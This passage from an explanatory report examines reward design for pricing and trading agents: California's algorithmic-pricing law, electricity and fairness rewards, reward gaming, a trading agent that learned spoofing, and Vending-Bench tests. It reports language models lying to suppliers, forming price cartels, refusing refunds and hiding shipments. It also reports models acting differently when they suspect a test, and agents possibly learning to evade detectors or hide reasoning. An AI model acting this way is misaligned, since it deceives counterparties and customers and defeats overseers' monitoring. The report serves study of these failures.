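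California's law applies to prices in general. Two amendments to the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. One of them, AB 325, regulates "common pricing algorithms", which have at least two users and use competitors' data to recommend or influence prices or other commercial terms.

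AB 325 prohibits firms from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, says the law mostly prohibits conduct that was already illegal, but makes it easier to bring a case. A complaint now has to show only that an agreement is plausible, and does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

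California's AB 325 does not affect firms that develop or use their own pricing tools, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. Two sellers that separately trained their own Q-learners, as in the 2020 experiment, would therefore fall outside its rules on common algorithms. Proving an agreement between them under the older rules would be difficult, because the firms would not have communicated or intended to raise prices together. AB 325 does not require either firm to add a term to its agent's reward or to check whether the agent has learned to keep prices high.

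## How are affordability and fairness built into prices for electricity and other services?

Where neither competition nor the law keeps prices down, a designer can include customers' costs in the reward. Most research on this concerns electricity, which households cannot easily do without. Designers usually also want prices to encourage demand response, in which customers use less power, or use it at another time, when supply is short. The results below all come from simulations, although several use real consumption data.

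### The common electricity reward

*A Dynamic pricing demand response algorithm for smart grid* (Lu, Hong and Zhang, 2018) describes an early example. Its agent sets retail prices for a supplier that buys power at a changing wholesale price. The agent learned by Q-learning, with a reward that covered both the supplier's profit and customers' costs. Lu and colleagues reported that it supported profit and reduced customers' energy costs, which they called a win-win.

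Cao, Sun and Zhao (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimizing Dynamic Pricing algorithm in smart grid*, write out a reward of this kind. For each customer and hour it is

reward = ρ × supplier's profit − (1 − ρ) × (bill + discomfort)

The supplier chooses ρ, the weight on its own profit. Discomfort is the cost to customers of using less than they wanted, and it rises faster than the amount they cut. Customers cut their use in proportion to the retail markup:

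use = normal use × (1 − ε × markup)

The markup is how far the retail price exceeds the wholesale price, as a share of the wholesale price, and ε measures how strongly customers respond.

Suppose a customer normally uses 10 kWh in an evening, the wholesale price is 10 cents, ε is 0.5, and a cut of x kWh causes discomfort worth 2x² cents. If the retail price cannot fall below the wholesale price, these are the best prices for four weights:

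| Weight on profit (ρ) | Retail price | Use | Profit | Bill | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20¢ | 5 kWh | 50¢ | 100¢ | 50¢ |
| 0.5 | 15¢ | 7.5 kWh | 38¢ | 113¢ | 13¢ |
| 0.4 | 12.5¢ | 8.75 kWh | 22¢ | 109¢ | 3¢ |
| ⅓ or less | 10¢ | 10 kWh | 0 | 100¢ | 0 |

As the weight on profit falls, the price falls and consumption rises. The customer in the first row pays the same bill as the customer in the last row but gets half as much electricity, so lower energy costs are weak evidence that customers are better off. The designer has to estimate a discomfort term that accounts for the electricity customers went without.

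Errors in that estimate affect some customers more than others. Cao and colleagues simulated three customers with different discomfort settings. Over the day, the customer with the lowest setting cut 60.4 kWh, while the one with the highest cut 40.0 kWh. The customer with the lowest setting also paid a higher average price than the other two. A household that cuts back because it cannot afford heating could look the same in consumption data as one that does not mind the cold.

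### Equal weights ignore the bill

With ρ at 0.5, the bill drops out of the reward, because every cent the customer pays is also a cent of income for the supplier. What remains is half of

−(wholesale cost of the power + discomfort)

The agent then uses the price only to control consumption, and the amount of money paid does not affect its reward. This did little harm in the example because customers responded strongly to a modest markup.

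Real households may respond far less to price. In *Stochastic Mixed-Integer Optimization of Dynamic Electricity Tariffs with Consumer Protection*, Kale, Apte and Gosavi (2026) studied a London trial in which the price sometimes rose from 11.76p to 67.20p per kWh. They estimate that the higher price cut evening use by about 5%. That corresponds to an ε of roughly 0.01 in the formula above, whereas Cao and colleagues assumed 0.7 at peak times.

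With equal weights, the best cut in electricity use in the example is 2.5 kWh. If ε were 0.01, the agent would have to charge $2.60 per kWh to achieve it, and the customer would pay $19.50 for an evening's power. An agent that maximised profit alone would charge $5.10 per kWh.

Researchers often add a limit for this reason. *A Hybrid Optimization Approach to Demand Response Management for the Smart Grid* (2015) caps the retailer's revenue because prices in the model would otherwise keep rising. *Optimal pricing for electricity retailers based on data-driven consumers' price-response* (2021) warns of a similar problem with customers who barely respond to prices and, in its model, cannot switch supplier.

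A regulator can also set the weight on customers' welfare indirectly, by deciding how much profit a monopoly may earn. In *Dynamic Pricing and Distributed Energy Management for Demand Response* (2016), the monopoly chooses the weight that yields exactly that profit. If the regulator in the first example allowed a profit of 22 cents, the supplier would set ρ at 0.4.

### Paying households to relieve the grid

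In *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning*, Pashaki, Maleki and Badiee (2026) trained an agent that pays households to use less electricity at busy times. Its reward combines the supplier's and households' gains, and deducts 15 points for each unit of demand above what the grid can carry. The deduction doubles if the agent offered no payment.

They tested it on July data from three homes in Austin, Texas, with a combined limit of 7 kW. The average daily peak fell from 11.89 kW to 7.60 kW, and the ratio of peak to average load fell from 1.84 to 1.42. The peak was still above the limit, which can happen when a limit is enforced only through a penalty. Average load also fell by 17%, so the households used less electricity overall rather than only moving their consumption to quieter hours.

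Pashaki and colleagues also varied a weight ρ, but here it sets households' income from payments against their discomfort. These are the results in cents:

| ρ | Payments | Discomfort | Households' net gain | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 116 | −114 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 96 | −85 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 69 | −51 | 74 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 14 | 29 | 40 |

The rise in payments follows from the formula. Leaving aside the grid penalties, the reward simplifies to

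wholesale cost saved − (1 − ρ) × (payments + discomfort)

At 0.9, a 10-cent payment lowers the agent's reward by only 1 cent, so the agent can pay generously. But discomfort also counts for only a tenth of its value, so the formula does not explain why discomfort fell so far.

The low weights also produced deals that no real household would take. At a weight of 0.1, one home received less than a cent for discomfort worth 92 cents, probably because the simulated home system could postpone appliances whenever it received an offer, without checking that the payment covered the inconvenience. A real customer would have left the scheme, and the supplier would have lost the profit shown in the table.

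Another weak point is that models disagree about when customers respond most. Cao and colleagues assumed an ε of 0.7 at peak times and 0.3 off-peak. The simpler method that Pashaki and colleagues used for comparison has 0.1 at peak times and 0.5 off-peak. An agent trained on one assumption would be badly prepared for a market that followed the other.

### When scarcity reaches the bill

Prices that rise with scarcity give customers the strongest reason to use less power when the grid most needs it, but they can also ruin a household financially. *Towards Affordable Energy* (Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when wholesale power cost $9 per kWh for more than 72 hours. Some residential customers received bills of over $10,000, and Texas later banned household plans tied directly to wholesale prices. At $9 per kWh, a home using 40 kWh a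 day would owe $1,080 for three days, compared with $18 at a fixed price of 15 cents.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues built a simulator in which the retail price stays at 15 cents and the agent offers credits of up to 10 cents per kWh. The reward, before scaling, is

0.3 × revenue − 0.5 × customers' cost − 0.2 × grid stress − 0.3 × rise in bill risk

Revenue here is net of wholesale cost. Bill risk is the average of the highest 5% of bills, a measure known as conditional value at risk. In tests with 50 buildings, the trained agent cut this average by 18% to 24% compared with offering no credits, and the utility's revenue stayed positive.

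That comparison reveals little about how well the agent timed its credits, because a constant credit of 3 cents on all consumption would lower every bill by 20% even if nobody used less power. The weights also encourage larger credits, since each dollar of credit lowers the agent's reward by 0.3 through lost revenue and raises it by 0.5 through lower customer costs. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recommend a weight on customers' cost at least as high as the weight on revenue. If the two were equal, the credits would cancel out of these terms, and only the bill-risk term would reward the agent for the money customers save.

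### What bill limits cost in London

Kale and colleagues measured how much relief for the grid a supplier gives up by protecting bills. They used an optimisation program instead of a learned agent to assign a low, normal or high price to every half-hour of 73 test days, based on data from the London trial. A simple rule that charged the high price at forecast peaks cut peak demand by 5.6%, but more than doubled average bills.

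The optimised schedules had to keep expected revenue within 3% of what a constant price would bring in. Some also limited how far the average bill could rise in each of four customer groups:

| Limit on each group's average bill | Cut in peak demand | Bill increase that 5% of households exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37% | 12.2% |
| 3% | 2.29% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 1.67% | 6.7% |
| 0.5% | 1.38% | 6.5% |

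The 3% limit had almost no downside, largely because the revenue limit had already ruled out the most expensive schedules. However, about 15% of households still paid over 3% more, and in the worst-affected group 31% did. This was possible because the limit applied to each group's average, which other households' savings kept within 3%.

Kale and colleagues then added limits for eight individual households with high evening use. With a 10% limit on those eight, the 95th-percentile increase across all households fell from 8.6% to 7.1%, and the cut in peak demand barely changed. With a 3% limit, the cut in peak demand almost disappeared.

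The four groups are based on what time of day people use power, so the study does not show whether poorer households were safe. It also averages each household's bill changes over the test days, which hides any single very expensive day.

### Similar prices for different groups

A designer may also want different groups of customers to pay similar prices. Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, put this into a reward with Jain's index, a measure from research on sharing computer networks:

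J = (sum of group prices)² / (number of groups × sum of squared group prices)

Each group's price is the average its members pay. The index is 1 if all groups pay the same. Prices of $5, $10 and $15 give 30² / (3 × 350), or 0.86, while prices of $15, $20 and $25 give 60² / (3 × 1,250), or 0.96. The second set scores better even though every group pays $10 more, because the same gaps are smaller relative to the prices.

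An agent could therefore raise its fairness score by charging more. Maestre and colleagues avoided this by applying the index to the gap between each price and the highest price allowed. With a maximum of $30, the first list becomes $25, $20 and $15 and scores 0.96, while the second becomes $15, $10 and $5 and scores 0.86. But if every group paid $29, the score would still be a perfect 1. The equality score for small traders has a similar problem when they all lose money.

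They tested the reward on four simulated groups. Two were less likely to buy at higher prices, one was more likely to, and one bought half the time whatever the price.

| Goal | Fairness | Expected revenue | Average price for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | 0.62 | 2,485 | 5.8, 2.0, 9.5, 9.8 |
| Revenue and fairness of 0.75 | 0.76 | 2,249 | 5.5, 2.1, 8.5, 6.6 |
| Revenue and fairness of 0.90 | 0.88 | 2,031 | 5.6, 2.0, 6.6, 6.8 |
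| Fairness only | 0.99 | 995 | 2.7, 2.9, 2.6, 2.7 |
| None (random prices) | 0.97 | 1,179 | 5.4, 5.5, 5.4, 5.5 |

A fairness target of 0.90 cost 18% of revenue, and nearly all the change came from lower prices for the two groups that had been paying most. The reward is highest when fairness matches the target, so an agent with a target of 0.75 loses reward if its fairness rises above that level.

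Random prices scored 0.97 because each group paid about the same on average, even though two people in the same group could pay very different amounts.

### Equal prices or equal benefits?

Later work examines whether equal prices are the right goal. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that pay households for power from their batteries, or for using less electricity, and sell the combined amount. Some households can offer much more than others. In the Norwegian data behind the case study, households that could offer more tended to have higher incomes.

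Suppose one household supplies 0.8 kWh for each cent per kWh it is offered, and another supplies 0.2 kWh. At 10 cents per kWh, they supply 8 and 2 kWh. If the trouble of providing each extra unit rises steadily from zero, a household's gain is half its payment, or 40 cents for the first and 10 cents for the second. Offering the first household 8 cents and the second 16 cents would give each a gain of about 26 cents. The company would get 9.6 kWh instead of 10 and pay about 2% more in total.

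In the two-household model, equalising prices never benefits the less flexible household and can exclude it. Equalising gains protects that household but never benefits the more flexible one. In the Norwegian case study, fully equal prices raised households' total gain by 29% and cut the company's profit by 2.3%. Fully equal gains raised the total by 50% and cut profit by 6.5%.

A third definition, under which everyone supplies similar amounts of energy, raised the total by 12% and cost 0.7%. The company cannot fully satisfy all three definitions without giving up all its profit, so someone has to choose among them. Fairness scores can also diverge during training. In *Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Peer-to-Peer Electricity Markets* (2025), one score settled well above a threshold of 0.8 and another slightly below it.

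### A price cap, a bill guarantee or a reward term?

These tools have different effects on how much electricity households save. Suppose power costs $2 per kWh during a four-hour shortage, when a household would normally use 6 kWh. The household saves 2 kWh if it gains $2 for each kWh saved, half a kWh if it gains 50 cents, and nothing if it gains 15 cents or less.

| Pricing | Use | Household pays | Supplier loses |
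|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 15¢ | 6 kWh | $0.90 | $11.10 |
| Scarcity price of $2 | 4 kWh | $8.00 | $0 |
| Scarcity price capped at 50¢ | 5.5 kWh | $2.75 | $8.25 |
| Scarcity price, total bill guaranteed not to exceed $1.50 | 6 kWh | $1.50 | $10.50 |
| Fixed price plus a credit of $1.85 per kWh saved | 4 kWh | −$3.10 | $11.10 |

A price cap protects the household only partly, because heavy users can still run up large bills, and it removes most of the incentive to save. The bill guarantee protects the household fully, but it makes all power after the first 0.75 kWh free. The credit preserves the full incentive without exposing the household to the scarcity price, but it requires an estimate of normal use, and a credit this large passes on everything the supplier saves. With a credit of $1, the supplier would lose $9.40 if the household still saved 2 kWh.

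Customers would most likely cover these losses through a higher fixed price, in effect buying insurance against scarcity prices. One such shortage a year would add about 0.4 cents per kWh for a household that uses 3,000 kWh annually.

A reward term doesn't guarantee any particular household an affordable bill, since the agent will let a bill rise whenever that improves the other terms enough. It is better suited to choosing among prices that are already acceptable. Of these options, a fixed price with credits for saving protects best against ruinous bills. If prices must vary, individual bills should have a hard limit, and the London results suggest setting it loosely.

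## How can an agent score well without serving the purpose?

An affordability term can fail because its weight is too low or because the agent finds a way to score well on it without making anything more affordable. The second failure is an example of reward gaming, which means raising a measured score without producing the result the score was meant to represent. An agent can do this without malfunctioning or breaking a rule, because training favours whatever earns the most reward, including strategies the designer never thought of.

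In markets, a reward may misvalue the agent's holdings, measure a public goal badly, or leave out conduct that matters. Earlier examples of faulty measures include an equality score that is perfect when all small traders lose the same amount, a quoting duty that a firm can meet with stub quotes or well-timed absences, and an inventory penalty that is lowest for an agent that never trades. Faulty valuations and omitted conduct can do as much damage, even when the reward measures only profit.

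### Profit at the agent's own prices

A market maker's wealth is its cash plus the value of its stock. The easiest way to value the stock is to use the market maker's own quotes, but Chan and Shelton warned that this would encourage the agent to raise its price whenever it owns shares and lower it whenever it owes them.

Suppose an agent owns 100 shares with a fair value of $100 each. It bids $99.98 and asks $100.02, and its reward is the change in its wealth, with its stock valued at the midpoint of its own quotes.

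1. The agent raises both quotes by $1, and nobody trades. Its midpoint is now $101, so its reward is $100.
2. An informed trader sells it 100 shares at the new bid of $100.98. The agent pays $10,098 for shares that the program values at $10,100, so its reward is $2.

This table compares the rewards under three ways of valuing the stock:

| Step | Agent's own midpoint | Fair value of $100 | Best rival bid of $99.97 |
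|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both quotes by $1 | +$100 | $0 | $0 |
| Buy 100 shares at $100.98 | +$2 | −$98 | −$101 |
| Total | +$102 | −$98 | −$101 |

The agent has lost $98 and received a reward of $102. It also owns twice as many shares as before, so raising its quotes by another dollar would earn it $200.

Valuing the stock at a fair price when the market closes would correct the total. The agent would then lose $200 on its 200 shares, and the day's rewards would add up to −$98. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a $200 loss ten minutes away would count for only about 48 cents.

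Chan and Shelton suggested substitutes for a fair price that the program cannot observe: other dealers' quotes, recent trade prices, the limits customers set on their orders, and opening and closing prices. They considered opening and closing prices especially informative because specialists at the New York Stock Exchange set them by balancing supply and demand. A substitute works only if the agent has little influence over it. In the example, the most recent trade was at the agent's own inflated bid, so valuing the stock at that price would have turned the $98 loss into a $98 gain.

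### Valuing stock at other traders' quotes

*The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) excludes the agent's own orders from the valuation. The program values shares the agent owns at the highest bid from anyone else, and shares it owes at the lowest asking price from anyone else. The last column of the table applies this rule. The agent no longer earns anything by raising its own quotes, and overpaying for shares counts as a loss straight away.

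The rule, however, uses only the best price, not the number of shares available at that price. Suppose the best rival bid is for 200 shares at $99.97 and the next is for 800 at $99.90. An agent selling 1,000 shares would receive $56 less than the amount used to calculate its reward. The reward's inventory penalty discourages large holdings but does not depend on how many shares other traders want.

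The other market makers in the simulation are learning too, and each one's quotes help determine the value of the others' stock. If two of them own shares and both raise their bids, each increases the other's reward. An agent could therefore still profit from raising its quotes if its rivals tended to follow, much as learned sellers can profit from each other's high prices. The rule also requires at least one rival quote, so it would not have worked for the lone market maker in the 2001 simulation.

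Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin show that market prices can stray from fundamental value when few traders are informed. In one run with 1% informed trading, the asset stayed overpriced for close to half the session and then fell, and all the market makers lost money. With 95% informed trading, the price was usually only one or two ticks from fundamental value. Rivals' quotes are therefore least reliable as a valuation when few customers know what the asset is worth. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin do not report that their agents gamed the valuation.

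### A trading agent that discovered manipulation

An accurate valuation shows how much an agent has earned, but not how it earned it. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether an agent with an ordinary profit reward would learn to manipulate a market by spoofing. US law defines spoofing as placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone trades with them. Such orders give other traders a false impression of supply or demand.

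Byrd used Q-learning to train an agent in the ABIDES simulator, with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. The agent's reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

Byrd first wrote a program that spoofed the market, and used records of its orders to train a recogniser. This is a neural network that examines a trader's last 20 actions and gives a score between 0 and 1, where a high score indicates spoofing. It made 37 errors on about 522,000 test sequences. Byrd then used it to guide the agent in two ways. Reward shaping reduced the reward for profitable trades:

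reward = profit × (1 − recogniser's score)

In action reranking, the program calculated before each choice how every available action would affect the score, then made suspicious actions less likely without changing the reward.

These are the average daily results. The last column adds up the results of all ten fast traders:

| Agent | Recogniser's score | Agent's profit | Fast traders' total |
|---|---|---|---|
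| Learner that could not cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$14,000 |
| Learner with no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$7,020,000 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$786,000 |
| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$768,000 |

The unguided agent learned to spoof although nothing in its reward referred to spoofing. Guidance cut the recogniser's score by at least 90% and the agent's profit by about two-thirds. The size of the profit loss is uncertain because the unguided agent earned between $23,644 and $120,997 depending on its order size, and the table uses the result for the largest size.

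The agent kept less than 1% of what the fast traders lost. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 ordinary traders, whose average results improved. Byrd suggests that the fast traders had been exploiting the ordinary traders and no longer could. A public-interest term that measured only ordinary traders' profits would therefore have rewarded the agent for manipulating the market. A designer who wants to discourage manipulation itself needs a term or a limit that applies to the agent's conduct.

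Barring the agent from canceling orders prevented spoofing completely. But a market maker has to cancel old quotes whenever it revises its prices, so this limit would make its job almost impossible. Guidance can also benefit the firm. The unguided agent occasionally suffered enormous losses, probably because other traders accepted orders meant to mislead them, and both kinds of guidance eliminated these losses.

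### Could an agent learn to evade the recogniser?

Byrd acknowledges that guidance can prevent only behaviour that the recogniser detects, and the shaped reward gives the agent a reason to find behaviour that the recogniser misses. Multiplying each strategy's average profit by one minus its average score gives a rough idea of the incentives. Unguided spoofing would still be worth about $15,100 a day, and the guided agent's strategy about $18,500. The learner that could not cancel orders earned only $405. Under the penalty, the most rewarding strategy was therefore a low-scoring one that was still very profitable, rather than the simple, honest one.

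That strategy may have been legitimate. The guided agents could place and cancel orders below the market price, which might have given them honest ways to earn more. But their profits were about 50 times those of the restricted learner, and the fast traders lost more than 50 times as much. These figures would also fit an agent that spoofed only occasionally or had learned a form of manipulation the recogniser missed. Byrd did not test an honest trader that used the same kinds of order, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

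Despite its high accuracy, the recogniser might do much worse on a different form of manipulation, because all its examples of spoofing came from one hand-written program. The recogniser also used only the type and direction of each order, since adding size and price did not improve its accuracy on those examples.

Agents can learn to evade detection when trained to do so. Byrd cites a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise its orders as market making while a detector learned to catch it. Nobody trained Byrd's agent to evade detection, but putting a recogniser in the reward creates a similar pressure.

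Byrd recommends using several recognisers together. A designer could also keep one of them out of training and use it only for testing, because a low score is much better evidence of good conduct if the agent was never rewarded for lowering it. As a further check, the designer could compare other traders' losses with those in an honest market.

The law may give firms little reason to take these precautions. The US definition of spoofing depends on intent, and the futures regulator's guidance says reckless trading does not qualify. Byrd infers that a firm whose agent accidentally learned to spoof might not have broken the rule.

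### Language models told to maximise a bank balance

A written goal can also leave out how the agent should behave. The company Andon Labs tests language models by having each one run a simulated vending machine for a year. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the model starts with $500, finds suppliers online, negotiates by email and pays $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds.

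Under the instructions, the model's "primary goal" is to maximise profits and its bank balance over the year, and it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. Unrealised profits do not count, so the model gains nothing by overvaluing its stock. But a saving raises the balance equally whether it came from hard bargaining or from a lie, and every refund the model refuses leaves more money in the account. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a stronger instruction from a February test, to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. Models given that wording might reasonably have taken it as permission to behave badly.

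In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several models run machines at the same location. They may cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it months later in the simulation.

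The most detailed recent results are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September. This table gives average balances from the single-player test and examples of conduct from both versions:

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
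| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused its request to pay $1.00. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

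Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the figure up. This avoids treating memory errors as deception. A supplier could not apply this test, because it sees only the email. If a developer used the test as a penalty in training, the model might learn to keep the evidence out of its reasoning, much as a trading agent might learn to evade a recogniser.

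### Did bad conduct raise the balance?

A lie that cuts the price of a soda by 35 cents clearly helps the agent in that transaction, but its effect on the final balance is harder to establish. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie, so deception was not necessary for a high score.

Comparisons between Claude models, however, weakly suggest that dishonest conduct raises scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model took part in fewer cartels than its predecessors and performed worse. Opus 5 then set a record for the time. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that during the test it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5.5 avoided cartels and earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but that gap is smaller than the ±$2,094 margin that Andon Labs'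 leaderboard gives for Opus 5 alone. The models also differ in many ways besides honesty, such as skill in finding suppliers.

Newer models do not always behave better either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 negotiated deceptively, which Opus 4.8 had largely stopped doing. Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Since the goal stayed much the same, the differences probably come mainly from how developers trained the models. A firm that switches models may therefore get quite different behaviour from the same instructions.

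### When the model suspects a test

The latest result raises doubts about what these simulations measure. In November, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had come twelfth at running a vending machine for a simulated year. The model suspected throughout that it was being tested, and recalled details of how the benchmark's paper modelled customer demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

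A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in a real business. Some evidence for this comes from a different kind of test, which tempted models to take improper shortcuts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls these results very tentative.

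Suspicion could also make a model behave worse, since it may see no harm in lying to suppliers it believes are simulated. Using real businesses removes part of this doubt. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Early entries sold very little. One that offers same-day funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503.

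## How are the weights chosen, and how much do results depend on them?

A numerical reward, unlike a written goal, needs weights, and how the designer chooses them determines whose priorities the agent follows. Researchers then have to work out how much of the agent's behaviour comes from the weights and how much from the market, the training algorithm or chance.

### Four ways to choose a weight

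| Method | What it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Train agents at many weights and pick one | Many training runs and a rule for picking | Usually the engineer |
| Set a target and adjust a multiplier until the agent meets it | A measured outcome and an acceptable level | Whoever sets the target |
| Ask stakeholders, or study their past choices | Outcomes they can compare, or good records | The people consulted, and whoever picks them |
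| Train one policy that takes the weight as an input | Practice across the whole range of weights | Whoever runs the agent |

Trial and error is the simplest method. Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, proposed three penalties for swings in the value of a market maker's inventory. They set the weights at 0.4, 0.07 and 0.3, within ranges where the agent still chose to trade. The weights are hard to interpret on their own because each multiplies a different quantity. The 0.07 applies to the square of a gain or loss and the 0.3 only to losses, so a $10 loss reduces the agent's reward by 7 points under the first of these penalties and 3 under the second, while a $1 loss reduces it by 0.07 and 0.3. The search also looked only for weights that kept the agent trading and did not measure what a narrower spread is worth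 to customers.

A target is easier for outsiders to discuss than a weight. A regulator may have a view on a 50-cent half-spread but not on a weight of 16.5. But the target has to be achievable, because if no policy can meet it, the multiplier keeps rising until profit hardly counts.

Stakeholders can help set a weight by comparing outcomes. In the one-decision market, the firm earns $34.15 an hour with a half-spread of 60 cents, $33.07 with 50 cents and $30.73 with 40 cents. A panel of stakeholders that prefers 50 cents would give up about $1.10 of hourly profit to cut the half-spread from 60 cents to 50, but not another $2.30 to cut it to 40. Its weight on a dollar of half-spread is therefore between about 11 and 23. A panel of pension funds would probably choose differently from a panel of the firm's shareholders.

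Designers can also infer weights from behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that nearly all the models of behaviour it covers are sensitive to a wrong assumption about the discount factor or about how actions change the world. Suppose a dealer gives up $1 now to spare customers one unit of harm ten steps later. The dealer's weight on that unit is at least $1.11 if the discount factor is 0.99, and at least $2.87 if it is 0.9. Even a correctly inferred weight reflects the dealer's priorities, which may differ from the public's.

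The last method postpones the decision. Óscar Fernández Vicente's 2025 thesis, *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, goes part of the way. One neural network predicts future profit, another predicts future inventory costs, and the agent takes the action with the highest

w × profit score + (1 − w) × inventory score

An operator could in principle change w during the day, but in the experiments Fernández Vicente trained a separate agent for each weight, and names this as a weakness of the method. One difficulty is that each network may estimate value as if its own objective will govern later decisions. If an action leaves the agent free to pursue either a large profit or an empty inventory, but not both, the sum includes the value of both.

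Training a policy with many reward weights avoids this problem, but a firm could then pass a regulator's test at one weight and trade at another. The regulator would therefore need a record of the weight in use.

### Seven rewards for a Bitcoin market maker

Sadighian (2020), in *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making*, carried out an early comparison of whole reward functions. The agents trained on eight days of recorded orders from the exchange BitMEX and traded on 30 later days. Sadighian combined each reward with six sets of inputs, two learning algorithms and two clocks. On the time clock, the agent acted at regular intervals. On the price clock, it acted after the price had moved by about 0.01%. This gave 168 results:

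| Reward | Profitable, time clock | Profitable, price clock | Best return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the value of holdings | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | −0.9% | −56.5% |
| The same, plus profit on completed trades | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 11.0% | −33.0% |
| Completed trades, half-spread bonus, part of paper losses | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 8.3% | −39.0% |
| Completed trades with capped gains, part of paper losses | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 11.9% | −38.4% |
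| Profit on completed trades only | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8.7% | −39.7% |
| Bonus for reaching a profit target, penalty for a set loss | 2 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | −32.5% |
| Risk-adjusted return | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 12.2% | −38.1% |

The reward in the top row left out trading fees, and agents trained on it lost money by trading too often. Agents rewarded only for completed trades tended to hold positions for a long time, even with large paper losses.

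Which reward looks best depends on the rest of the setup. Rewarding profit on completed trades failed in every run on the time clock but succeeded in half of those on the price clock. One algorithm was profitable in 29 of 84 runs and the other in 9. With the profit-target reward, the time clock and the better algorithm, the return was −32.5% for one set of inputs and 17.6% for another that also included the size of orders in the book. The study reports only one return for each combination, so readers can't tell how much of that gap is due to chance.

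The best of the 168 agents barely beat buying and holding Bitcoin, which returned 16.3%. Sadighian also chose the weight on paper losses by its results on the 30 days of test data, so those days were no longer a fair test for the two rewards that used that weight.

Designers cannot copy a weight like this 0.35 from another study without checking the formula, because the same number can have different effects. In Sadighian's formula, it removes all paper gains and counts 35% of paper losses. Sadighian based the idea on the asymmetric damping of Spooner and colleagues, where a factor of 0.35 would count 65% of gains and all losses.

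### Ten penalty factors

Fernández Vicente varied the weight within a single formula, the inventory penalty that takes a share of each reward. The agent competed in a simulated market against two simple rivals, one with random quotes and one that kept the same quotes all session. Fifty investors traded with whichever market maker was cheapest. These are the agent's returns in new sessions:

| Penalty factor | Return |
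|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5% |
| 0.2 | 28.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% |
| 0.8 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 5 | −0.2% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

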